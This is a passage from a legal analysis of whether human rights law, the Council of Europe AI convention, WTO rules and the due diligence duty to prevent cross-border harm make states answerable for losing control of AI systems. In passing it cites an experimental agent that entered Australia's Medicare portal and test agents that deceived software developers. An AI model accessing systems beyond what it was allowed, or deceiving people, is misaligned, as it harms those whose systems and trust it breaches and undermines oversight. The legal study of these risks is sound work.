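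The requirement of jurisdiction is different, because Article 1 limits the duty itself. In the Strasbourg court's view, France has no duty under the Convention towards the woman in Portugal, so finding a better claimant would not help. This is a bigger obstacle than the one the gap argument identifies, and it remains even after an accident, when the victims are known. If an agent from a French laboratory shut down a hospital in Lisbon and patients died, their families would still have no claim against France in Strasbourg unless the court changed its mind. They might have one under the Inter-American Court's approach, but that court has no authority over France.

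Where the duty exists, it can be enforced without a victim. Under Article 33 of the European Convention, one state may bring a case against another without having suffered any harm, though governments rarely do this over matters that don't affect them. The Human Rights Committee questions governments on their regular reports under the ICCPR and could ask the United States how it supervises AI developers. National courts can also have broader rules on who may sue. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and to private life to order the Netherlands to cut its emissions, in a case brought by Urgenda, an environmental foundation. The court did not ask whether Urgenda was a victim, because Dutch law allows foundations to sue in the general interest. A similar foundation could try to make a government regulate AI, although it would need much better evidence of the risk of extinction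 than now exists.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, adopted a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024. Druzin and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but complain that it does not specifically address extinction. The drafters deliberately kept the convention's principles general.

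The convention covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement. Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This duty applies before there is a victim, and it could extend to loss of control, although the text does not mention it specifically. The same article requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with those values, but a government that did so honestly and decided against a ban would have complied.

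The convention fully covers public authorities and companies that act for them. Each party must also address the risks from other private actors, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. A state could therefore join the treaty without imposing those obligations on companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

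The convention's exceptions matter just as much for loss of control. National defence is outside the convention, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI could have claimed this exemption for the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal. The best reply would be that running an agent on the open internet without full safeguards is the kind of testing that can interfere with people's rights. The UK institute is a public authority, but the government might argue that the institute's tests of hacking ability are exempt because they serve national security.

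The convention does not set up a court or let individuals complain to an international body. Parties must provide remedies in their own legal systems and report to a conference of the parties. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Until a signatory ratifies the convention, it is not bound to carry it out, and its main legal obligation is not to defeat the convention's object and purpose. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by mid-2025.

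## The EC–Biotech dispute and source-code clauses: what trade law covers

The Council of Europe's AI convention has no court, whereas governments have brought more than 600 disputes under the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. These agreements apply only when a government measure, such as a tariff, product standard or ban, affects trade in goods or services.

An escaped AI model is not a government measure, so a state cannot challenge it at the WTO. The host state's failure to supervise the developer can count as a measure, but the complainant must still name an obligation that the failure breached. The WTO agreements do not generally require a state to ensure that its companies' products are safe for foreigners. Their obligations mostly concern restricting or discriminating against other countries' products without good reason. If another state banned the model,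 the developer's home state could challenge the ban. Trade law therefore applies to how governments respond to a risk, and the risk itself matters only as a possible justification for the response.

### Europe's delays over modified crops

*EC–Biotech* was a dispute over Europe's response to genetically modified crops, then a new technology with uncertain dangers. The European Communities (EC), the EU's name at the WTO until 2009, required approval before anyone could sell such a crop. Approvals stopped in the late 1990s, and some member states also banned crops that the EC had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported modified crops, complained in 2003. The EC argued, according to the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, that it had a legitimate right to assess the products' risks carefully before allowing them onto the market.

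In September 2006, a WTO panel found that a general moratorium on biotech approvals had been in effect in the EC in August 2003, according to the case summary *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. Nobody had formally adopted the moratorium, but five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals by what they did or failed to do. The panel regarded the moratorium as a decision to postpone decisions, not as a safety measure, so the EC did not have to support it with a risk assessment. But the moratorium had caused undue delay, which the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) forbids. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual approval procedures it examined.

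The national bans failed because none of them was based on a risk assessment, as the SPS Agreement requires. The agreement allows provisional measures when there is too little evidence for an assessment, but the panel saw no sign of that here. The EC's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops and given favourable opinions.

The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe. According to IELP Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim report, the panel also did not examine the EC's right to require approval before sale. The EC could keep its approval system as long as it produced decisions.

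The EC argued that precaution is a general principle of international law. The WTO panel left that question open because it could settle the claims without answering it. Its report, *European Communities* (2006), quotes a 1998 ruling on hormone-treated beef by the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal. The Appellate Body ruled that precaution does not by itself excuse a measure that breaches the SPS Agreement. But it said a panel weighing the evidence should remember that "responsible, representative governments commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" where damage to health may be irreversible.

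*Whither Science in WTO Dispute Settlement?* (2008) criticises the panel for leaving little room for precaution, and argues that its approach is unsuitable for new technologies about which little is known. The criticism is a fair warning about later cases, though in this one the member states had banned crops that Europe's own experts had already studied. There might be no such studies to contradict a government's worries about a new AI model.

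### Banning a foreign AI model

If Australia had responded to the Medicare breach by banning the sale of all OpenAI's models until the company passed a safety test, and the United States had challenged the ban, the SPS Agreement and its strict requirement for a risk assessment would not have applied. That agreement deals with pests, diseases and contaminants in food. The case would have been decided under the WTO's rules for other goods and for services.

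The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory requirements for products. It was written for goods, and it is uncertain whether it extends to a model that customers use over the internet. A model built into a car or a robot would be an easier case. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, lists the agreement's coverage of online models among the unsolved problems of applying it to AI. A South Korean trade official, 고 (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, points out that the agreement was designed for tangible goods with fixed characteristics, whereas AI changes and is both a good and a service.

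If the agreement did apply, Article 2.2 would forbid Australia to restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. The article's non-exhaustive list of legitimate objectives includes national security and human safety. Australia could skip the usual advance notice to other members in an urgent case. It would have more trouble defending a ban on selling OpenAI's products in Australia as necessary, because the model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale and the ban would not have kept it out. The ban would be easier to defend if a model on sale had misbehaved while customers were using it, and if the ban lasted only until the developer had fixed the fault.

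The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) fits a rented AI model better. It forbids members to treat one foreign country's services worse than another's. Members must also grant market access and treat foreign companies as well as domestic ones, but only in the services they have listed. Many members, including Australia, listed computer services in the 1990s, and the United States could argue that access to an AI model is a computer service. It would then point to any comparable model, from China or an Australian start-up, that Australia had left on sale without a test.

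Australia could still rely on the general exceptions. Both GATS and the main agreement on goods allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. Australia's case under that exception would be weak after the Medicare breach, which endangered nobody, but strong if an agent had disabled a hospital. GATS also permits measures necessary to maintain public order, if there is a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. It also permits measures necessary to secure compliance with laws on matters such as privacy and safety, and Australia could cite its law against unauthorised access to computers.

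Two earlier rulings suggest how a panel would approach these exceptions. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos, holding that each country may choose its own level of protection and that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. This would help a government that fears AI more than most experts do, though the harm from asbestos was already well established. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that a US ban on online gambling was necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A state that bans a foreign model would run the same risk if it exempted its own developers.

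The security exceptions let a state do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. The most relevant is a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States rejects such review when others challenge its own measures. A minor intrusion by an ally's company would hardly qualify, but an AI system that was disabling networks in several countries might. The exceptions also cover action that a state takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so trade law would not prevent states from disconnecting a system if the Security Council ordered them to.

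A ban that was evenly applied, supported by evidence and aimed at the models that caused the danger would probably survive a challenge. A long refusal to decide might not, as the EC found, because the TBT Agreement also requires governments to complete product tests as quickly as possible. Even a successful challenge might achieve little, because a losing government can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has not functioned since the end of the 2010s.

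### Trade objections to AI rules

Governments often raise complaints in WTO committees without starting a formal dispute. In *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, Lachmann (2025) counted 47 such complaints about digital products in the TBT committee up to the summer of 2025. No complaint about digital trade in the survey had become a formal dispute. China raised a complaint in 2022 about the EU's draft AI Act, which sets safety requirements for some AI systems. It objected to the penalties and considered the definition of an AI system too broad. The EU answered that the definition overlapped with the OECD's, and kept it broad in the final law. The EU did not argue that AI fell outside the TBT Agreement, which suggests that governments may care less than scholars about the line between goods and services.

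China raised a related objection in June 2026, this time in the WTO's services council. Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) reports that China asked the EU to delete or amend parts of a draft cybersecurity law. The draft would let the EU identify "countries of cybersecurity concern" and exclude "high-risk suppliers", partly on the basis of "non-technical risks". The draft is not an AI safety law, but governments could easily write AI safety rules in the same way. A rule that excludes models because of their country of origin is much more vulnerable to challenge under trade law than one that excludes any model that fails a test.

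### Source code and safety inspections

Some trade agreements restrict what a regulator may demand to see, because software companies feared that governments would make them hand over trade secrets in return for access to a market. Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada agreement (USMCA), which Global Affairs Canada publishes as the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, forbids each country to require access to the source code of software owned by a person of another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers an algorithm expressed in the code, and the agreement defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result".

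The article has an exception for regulators and courts. They may require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if they protect it against unauthorised disclosure.

*Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), by the American campaign group Public Citizen, argues that the exception is too narrow. The group says regulators can see the code only after documented harm, and may be unable to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. It also worries about audits by independent experts. But its summary of the exception leaves out the words "inspection" and "examination", neither of which requires that anything has gone wrong. The real difficulty is the word "specific". A Canadian regulator could probably demand the code of a particular American model it was about to examine,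 but a standing rule that every foreign developer must deposit its code before selling anything would be harder to fit under the exception. To defend such a rule, Canada could invoke the general exceptions, which the USMCA borrows from GATS.

The free trade agreement between the EU and New Zealand, in force since May 2024, has a similar prohibition but a clearer exception. It preserves the right of regulators, courts and product certification bodies to see source code before or after the software goes on sale, to check whether it complies with the law. This allows routine inspections before any harm occurs, including by certification bodies that may be private. Governments that want AI models inspected without trade disputes would do better to copy this text.

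Even the USMCA clause hinders AI safety less than it first appears to. Testers learn about a model mainly by running it, as the UK's AI Security Institute did, which requires access to the model but not to its source code. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine most of its behaviour, are not source code in the ordinary sense. A developer might still argue that they express an algorithm, which would bring them under the clause. The *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, published by ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the agreement's 2026 review, not a confirmed proposal.

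The USMCA clause also protects only foreign-owned software, so it does not restrict what the United States may demand from OpenAI or Anthropic. As their host state, the United States is in the best position to inspect them before an accident.

### Models sold across borders

According to the gap argument, loss of control has no connection with trade, yet AI companies sell access to their most advanced models all over the world, and the European Parliament (2026) describes AI as reshaping trade in goods, services and data. The products are traded, but the harm often has nothing to do with a sale. OpenAI's agent was not working for an Australian customer when it entered the Medicare portal, and the software developers whom the British institute's agents deceived had not bought anything.

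Even when a sale leads to the harm, it does not give the victim's state a claim under trade law. If a hospital in Lisbon subscribed to an American AI agent and the agent shut down the hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the company for breach of contract. But the United States would not have breached a WTO obligation by allowing the sale. If Portugal or the EU then restricted the product, trade law would apply to the restriction, and the injured side would have to justify it.

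Da Fonseca Azevedo counted five newer agreements with provisions on AI as of 2024. Most of these provisions only encourage governments to cooperate on frameworks for safe and trustworthy use. They do not oblige a host state to keep a developer's AI agents under control.

Trade is more useful as leverage. In a 2001 ruling on American restrictions on imported shrimp, the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could make imports depend on whether foreign fleets protected sea turtles. The ruling relied on an exception for natural resources, which would not cover AI. But a large market such as the EU could try a similar approach under the exceptions for life, health or public order. It could admit a company's models only if the company secured its training runs in California. This might have covered even the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal. The approach would work only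 with developers that want to sell in Europe, and the duty to take precautions would come from European law.

An experimental crop has already escaped much as an experimental AI agent might. In 2006 the US authorities announced that American commercial rice contained traces of LL601, a genetically modified variety that its developer had grown in field trials but nobody had approved for sale. The EU then required certificates that imports of American long-grain rice were free of it. A WTO panel could have ruled on the certificate requirement, but not on the escape. American farmers who had lost sales sued Bayer, the company responsible for the rice, in the US courts, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay them up to $750 million.

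## From Trail Smelter to the 2025 climate opinion: the duty to prevent cross-border harm

A WTO panel had no power to decide whether the United States should have kept its experimental rice from escaping, but general international law has a rule on such failures. A state must use due diligence to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from seriously harming other states, even when a private company carries them out. This duty is the best available answer to the claim that no state has done wrong when control over an AI is lost, although lawyers disagree about whether it extends beyond environmental harm.

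*Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) traces the idea to the nineteenth century. (Penelope Ridings is the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on due diligence, so she writes the reports that the Commission debates.) One of her early examples is the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, and the British authorities let them sail despite warnings from American diplomats. The tribunal rejected Britain's argument that its own law gave officials too little power to stop the ships, and ordered it to pay $15.5 million in gold. A government without any AI legislation could expect a tribunal to reject the same argument.

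### The smelter at Trail

A private Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail in British Columbia, about 11 kilometres from the US border. In the 1920s it built two taller chimneys and increased its output. The wind then carried more sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. Canadian courts did not hear claims about damage to foreign land, so farmers there could not easily sue the company, and the two governments took over the dispute.

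In 1931 a joint US–Canadian commission recommended a payment of $350,000 for the damage up to the end of that year. Canada agreed to pay it in a treaty of 1935, which also set up a tribunal to deal with later damage. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000 for harm to farmland and timber between 1932 and October 1937. The United States had claimed about $2 million, part of it for the violation of its sovereignty, which the tribunal thought the treaty did not cover.

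In its final award of 1941, the tribunal found no proof of further damage but set rules for the smelter's future operation. The company had to measure the wind and the gas and keep its sulphur emissions below limits that varied with the season, the time of day and the weather. The United States would be entitled to an indemnity for any damage the fumes still caused, even if the smelter had kept to the limits. This part of the award is closer to strict liability than to due diligence.

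The award is famous mainly for the principle that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes "injury by fumes" in another state, if the case is of "serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises the principle without mentioning fumes, as most lawyers now do.

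*Trail Smelter* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had already agreed to pay for the earlier damage, so the tribunal did not have to decide from scratch whether a state is responsible for a private smelter. The tribunal also found few international decisions to follow and relied heavily on decisions in disputes between American states, as the treaty allowed. The principle gets its authority from the courts and governments that later adopted it.

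The tribunal described Canada's duty as seeing to it that the smelter behaved consistently with Canada's own obligations. It did not treat the company as an arm of the government, although its description of Canada as "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter" sounds like attribution.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ considered what a state must know before it can breach the duty. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The United Kingdom could not prove who had laid the mines.

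The Court held that a state does not necessarily know of everything that happens on its territory, so the presence of the mines neither proved that Albania knew of them nor shifted the burden of proof. But a victim usually cannot investigate on another state's territory, so the Court let the United Kingdom rely on indirect evidence, provided that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court inferred that Albania must have known of the mines, because it had kept a close watch on the strait and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying them.

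Albania should therefore have warned shipping in general and the approaching warships in particular. If someone had laid the mines only the night before, it might have been too late for a general warning. But the Albanian authorities did nothing in the nearly two hours between a lookout's report of the ships and the first explosion. In December 1949 the Court set the compensation at £843,947, most of it for the loss of one destroyer. Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s, when it agreed to pay $2 million.

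The judgment contains the broadest statement of the duty, under which a state may not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States". This wording is not limited to pollution, or even to physical damage. UNIDIR derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that it could prevent or reduce the harm by taking reasonable action.

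### Pulp mills on the River Uruguay

*Pulp Mills* (2010) largely prevents a government from avoiding the knowledge condition by not looking. Uruguay had authorised two foreign companies to build pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina, but only the Finnish company Botnia built there. Its mill opened in 2007. Argentina complained under a 1975 treaty between the two countries that Uruguay had not consulted it properly and that the mill would pollute the river.

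The ICJ agreed that Uruguay had violated the treaty by issuing its permits without first informing the joint river commission. But it found that Argentina had not proved the mill was polluting the river in breach of the treaty. The Court held that its finding of a procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina, and it refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill or pay compensation.

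The judgment matters more for what the Court said about general international law. A state must assess the environmental impact of a proposed industrial activity that risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The assessment must come before the project starts, and monitoring must continue afterwards. The Court left the contents of the assessment to each state's law, which gives a reluctant government considerable freedom. It also held that due diligence requires a state to pass suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance against both public and private operators.

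In 2015 the Court applied the same requirement to Costa Rica, which had built a road beside a river on the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the risk. Costa Rica was in breach even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. This matters for loss of control because a state does not breach a duty to prevent an event until the event occurs, and enforcing the duty after a permanent loss of control would be too late. A duty to assess the risk can be enforced while there is still time to act on the assessment.

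### The climate opinion of 2025

In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the ICJ applied the duty to a problem with millions of private sources and victims in every country. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion on the initiative of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges unanimously found that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system.

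The Court called the standard of due diligence "stringent", according to Ridings, but did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. It listed factors to consider, including scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, and each state's capabilities. The test is objective, so a government does not meet it merely by believing it has done enough.

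Some states had argued that climate change has too many causes for the ordinary rules of responsibility to work. The Court replied that scientists can estimate each state's contribution to global emissions and that an injured state may hold each wrongdoer responsible separately. A state seeking compensation must still show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrong and its injury, which courts would have to examine case by case. Causation would often be easier to prove after a loss of control over AI, because one developer trained the system and one operator ran it. It would be just as hard to prove if AI agents from many companies contributed to a failure that none would have caused alone.

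The opinion is clearest about private emitters. Ridings reports that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit their emissions. The Court did not have to attribute emissions from private factories and power stations to the state, because the wrong would be the state's own failure to regulate them.

This reasoning is harder to apply to AI because the evidence is different. The Court relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, so few states could seriously dispute the danger. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, but its expert authors decide what it says, and governments have not endorsed its findings in the same way.

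An advisory opinion is not binding, and the Court awarded no remedy because there was no defendant. In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution supporting the opinion. The United States voted against the resolution, and its representative objected to what she called inappropriate political demands about fossil fuels. Her objection concerned climate policy and does not show that the United States rejects the duty to prevent cross-border harm.

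### The elements of the duty

A claimant first has to show that the activity took place under the other state's jurisdiction or control. This normally means on that state's territory, where its government can make laws and send inspectors. UNIDIR describes this as power over the source of the risk. The government does not have to control the company's decisions in the way Article 8 requires for attribution. Canada, for example, could make the smelter change its methods even though it did not run the smelter.

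The state must also have known of the risk, or should have known. In his *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026), Mario Oyarzábal, an Argentine member of the ILC, connects this second possibility with the vigilance expected of good government. He argues that a state with better technology can fairly be expected to know more. A government that runs its own laboratory for testing AI models would find it harder to plead ignorance than one that has never tested any. A government that wanted to avoid responsibility might therefore prefer not to test. The duty to assess risks in advance is the main protection against this, where it applies.

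The duty applies only to harm above a certain threshold. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal referred to serious consequences, whereas later cases usually require "significant" harm. The ILC explains that significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. Likelihood matters too, and the Commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of leading scholars, used a similar definition in a resolution on harm to areas outside any state's jurisdiction.

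This test is much easier to meet than the "real and imminent" risk test that the European Court of Human Rights applies under the right to life. A permanent loss of control could meet it even if the probability were small. A claimant would still need evidence that the risk is more than speculative, and neither definition gives a figure for how probable the harm must be.

Finally, the state must have failed to take suitable measures. According to Ridings, diligence requires a state to use adequate means and make the best possible efforts, and what this involves varies with technology, urgency and the degree of risk. It also varies with the state's capacity, which Oyarzábal wants courts to consider without letting the standard become completely relative. He adds that poorer states may need international cooperation to meet it. Few of the states that host leading AI developers could argue that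 they lack the money or expertise to supervise those developers.

### Why the private act need not be the state's

The wrong in such a claim is the government's own omission, so the claimant does not have to attribute the private act to the state. Officials who fail to inspect a plant or issue a warning are state organs, and their conduct is attributable to the state under Article 4. The claimant does not need to rely on *Nicaragua*, *Tadić* or any theory that AI agents are state agents.

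A state can breach a duty to prevent harm even when the harm is not attributable to it, as Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia shows. In 2007 the ICJ refused to attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia for lack of effective control, but held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide because it had influence over the killers, knew of the serious danger and did nothing. That duty came from the Genocide Convention, but the same reasoning about omissions applies to the duty to prevent cross-border harm.

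The judgment also shows why it can be hard to get compensation for an omission. Bosnia received none for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because it had not shown with enough certainty that the killings would have stopped if Serbia had acted. Similarly, a state harmed by a runaway AI system might prove that the host state never inspected the developer but be unable to prove that an inspector would have found the fault. Causation was easier to show in *Corfu Channel* because a warning would have given the ships a chance to stop.

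The duty to prevent cross-border harm therefore partly answers the gap argument. Under it, a state can be held responsible, though only for neglect, and it may owe little or no compensation. The duty also does not require an identifiable individual victim, because states owe it to each other. They do not need to know beforehand whose farm or power station will be harmed.

### The ILC's articles on prevention

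In 2001, the year it finished the Articles on State Responsibility, the ILC also adopted 19 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from lawful but hazardous activities. Article 3 imposes an obligation of conduct, not of result. As UNIDIR quotes it, the state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk.

The remaining articles turn this general duty into a procedure:

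- Nobody may carry on such an activity without the state's prior authorisation, and the state must base its decision on an assessment of the risk.
- If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the states likely to suffer it and allow them up to six months to reply before it decides.
- The states concerned must consult, at the request of any of them, and seek a solution that balances their interests.
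- In an emergency, the state must notify the others without delay and by the fastest means available.

A state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, but it must cooperate in good faith and provide what it can. An AI developer and its government would probably rely on this exception often. Otherwise, the procedure would suit a licensing system for dangerous AI training runs fairly well. The obligation to report emergencies quickly would be especially useful, given that OpenAI documented the Medicare breach almost a month before telling Australia about it.

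The General Assembly has commended the articles to governments but has not turned them into a treaty. Parts of them, such as the duty to assess risks, also reflect customary international law, but the six-month waiting period is harder to find in custom.

The main difficulty for software is Article 1, which covers only activities that risk causing significant harm "through their physical consequences". The ILC added these words to keep the subject manageable by excluding cases such as a government that harms its neighbours by changing its interest rates. Its commentary goes further and requires the activity itself to have a physical quality from which the harm flows. In the commentary's example of a weapons depot, the articles cover the risk that the explosives will blow up by accident but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war.

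This limit clearly excludes the incidents in which an agent only reads or copies data. It would also exclude an AI system that caused a financial crash or wiped a foreign company's records, however large the losses. The duty would cover a fire in an overheated data centre that spread poisonous smoke across a border, but it would cover the same kind of fire in any warehouse, and the data centre fire would have nothing to do with loss of control.

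The difficult case is software that causes physical damage at a distance. Suppose an agent running in one country shuts down the electricity grid in another, and patients die when their ventilators stop. The deaths are physical, but the danger comes from the agent's instructions and the grid's response to them, and has little to do with the data centre's heat and electricity. On a strict reading of the commentary, the activity lacks the necessary physical quality. A more generous reading would rely on the ILC's reason for adding the limit, which was to exclude economic policy. A blackout that kills patients is much more like an industrial accident than a change in interest rates. The generous reading seems better suited to the articles' purpose, but the commentary's wording favours the strict one, and no court has had to choose between them.

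A claimant could also avoid the problem by relying on customary law instead of the articles. Article 18 preserves states' other obligations under treaties and custom, so the limit in Article 1 applies to the Commission's articles but not necessarily to customary law. The claimant would then have to show that custom contains a wider duty.

### A general duty or only a standard?

The central dispute about due diligence is whether such a wider duty exists. On one view, due diligence is a free-standing obligation that requires every state to take reasonable care that nobody uses its territory, by whatever means, to injure the rights of other states. On the other view, it is only a standard by which courts measure compliance with a particular rule, such as the duty to prevent environmental damage or genocide, and it does not apply where no such rule exists.

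The outcome of a case about AI could depend on whether due diligence is a free-standing duty or only a standard for applying other rules. If an escaped AI agent corrupted a foreign central bank's records, the injured state could rely on a free-standing duty and argue that the host state had not supervised the developer. If diligence is only a standard, the injured state would first have to find a specific rule that covers damage to bank records, and the environmental rule does not.

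*Corfu Channel* is the best authority for a general duty, because the Court described an obligation of every state and did not confine it to mines or the sea. *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024), the outline on which the ILC adopted the topic, notes that courts derived diligence from the idea that states must not let others use their territory to harm the rights and interests of other states. The general duty is also older than the environmental rule. In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber treated protecting other states' rights as a duty that comes with exclusive authority over a territory. It would be odd if a state had that authority over its data centres without the corresponding duty.

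Ridings (2026) observes in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* that scholars have nevertheless moved towards the second view in recent decades. Besson (2023), for example, writes in *Due diligence in international law* of a due diligence "standard" in general international law and of "obligations" in its special branches. A practical objection to the general duty is that diligence has meant different things in different fields. French and Stephens (2014) explain in *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report* that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, set up a study group to find out how much these meanings have in common. According to Oyarzábal, the association later discontinued a study group on the subject because it had no workable method for comparing the fields. He warns that moving rules from environmental law into general law could distort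 them.

The climate opinion did not settle whether due diligence is a general duty or only a standard of conduct. The ICJ called it a standard of conduct, which favours the second view, but it also placed environmental prevention within the broader principle of *Corfu Channel*. In her 2026 lecture, Ridings asks whether the Court left room for a general duty or limited diligence to a standard. The opinion supports either reading, because the General Assembly's questions were about climate change and the judges did not need to decide the broader question.

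Oyarzábal suggests treating a no-harm rule as the broad foundation, under which states may not allow harmful activities within their jurisdiction or control. The prevention principle would be the detailed version of that rule for the environment, with its threshold of significant harm and its impact assessments. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with the prevention principle. This approach would leave room for a duty concerning AI under the no-harm rule, but the most useful environmental requirements, such as the prior assessment of risks, would not automatically apply to AI.

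A free-standing duty would remove the need for attribution, but it still would not cover every kind of harm. The duty in *Corfu Channel* concerns acts contrary to the *rights* of other states, and Ridings asks which rights are enough to trigger it. A state whose computers an agent has entered would have to say which of its rights the intrusion infringed, which would again raise the disputed question of whether unauthorised access violates sovereignty.

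### The Commission's current work

The International Law Commission (ILC) took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. According to the outline in the ILC's *Due diligence in international law* (2026), Ridings reviewed more than a century of material in her first report, dated 4 March 2026, and listed the questions to answer. According to UNIDIR, she acknowledges in the report that the legal character of diligence is uncertain, and proposes to identify elements common to general international law and its special branches, possibly including cyberspace.

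The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) shows that members debated the report from 30 June to 6 July and that Ridings summed up on 7 July. The Commission sent draft provisions on several other topics to its drafting committee during the 2026 session, but none on due diligence. Oyarzábal agreed with Ridings that it was too early to take a firm position on whether diligence is a primary obligation. He asked for a second report that would go beyond mapping the material and resolve some of the ambiguities.

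He also described what governments had said in the climate proceedings. Most of them connected diligence with primary obligations in some way. That fits either view, since a standard can form part of a primary rule. Several went much further, arguing for an independent duty that extends beyond the environment and has no minimum threshold of harm. If the Commission accepted their position, it would have to explain how the new duty relates to its 2001 articles, which do have a threshold.

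The Commission published its annual report on 14 September. Governments began debating it in New York on 26 October, according to the UN General Assembly Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). Their reactions will help determine whether a general duty counts as custom.

Ridings's 2025 talk, UNIDIR's summary of her report and Oyarzábal's statement in the July debate all discuss cyberspace, but none mentions AI. Oyarzábal does ask whether the duty depends on territory at all, which could matter a great deal for AI. He contrasts the older cases about neighbouring states with problems that have no clear location, and thinks the first report largely left the question unaddressed. The Trail smelter stood in one place, and everyone knew which government could regulate it. An AI company may have its staff in one country and rent servers in several others, and each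 of those governments could say that another was better placed to act.

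## Would the duty have bound the United States in 2026?

The United States was clearly the host state for the Medicare breach. OpenAI is an American company, its staff set the task and ran the model, and the US government could have told the company what precautions to take. The harder questions are whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers software, what the government could have foreseen, and what it should have done. The case against the United States over the June breach is weak, but the disclosures that followed would make a case over any later breach stronger.

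### Does the duty cover software?

In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that the duty is binding. They wrote the chapter in 2021 for a handbook on AI and warfare, but much of the argument also applies in peacetime. They treat due diligence as a standard of conduct that appears in a "patchwork" of obligations, and find two general obligations that cover AI.

The *Corfu Channel* principle is the duty stated in the case of that name. The separate no-harm principle covers significant harm across a border, even when the activity is lawful and infringes nobody's rights. It does not require the state to know of a particular act. A risk of harm is enough, and the state has to keep up with the science that might reveal one.

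Neither principle fits the Medicare breach well. Applying the *Corfu Channel* principle depends on whether unauthorised access violates sovereignty, which is disputed. The no-harm principle avoids that dispute but covers only significant harm, which copying aggregate statistics probably did not cause.

The International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles on prevention to activities with physical consequences. Coco and Dias reply that the limit was practical and that the customary principle extends to some other kinds of harm. They cite claims for lost revenue and for anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and a 1936 convention on harmful broadcasts. The nuclear example is weak support, because the anxiety came from a physical danger. The broadcasting convention is closer to AI, because a broadcast does harm only through its content, but in that case the states had agreed on a specific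 treaty.

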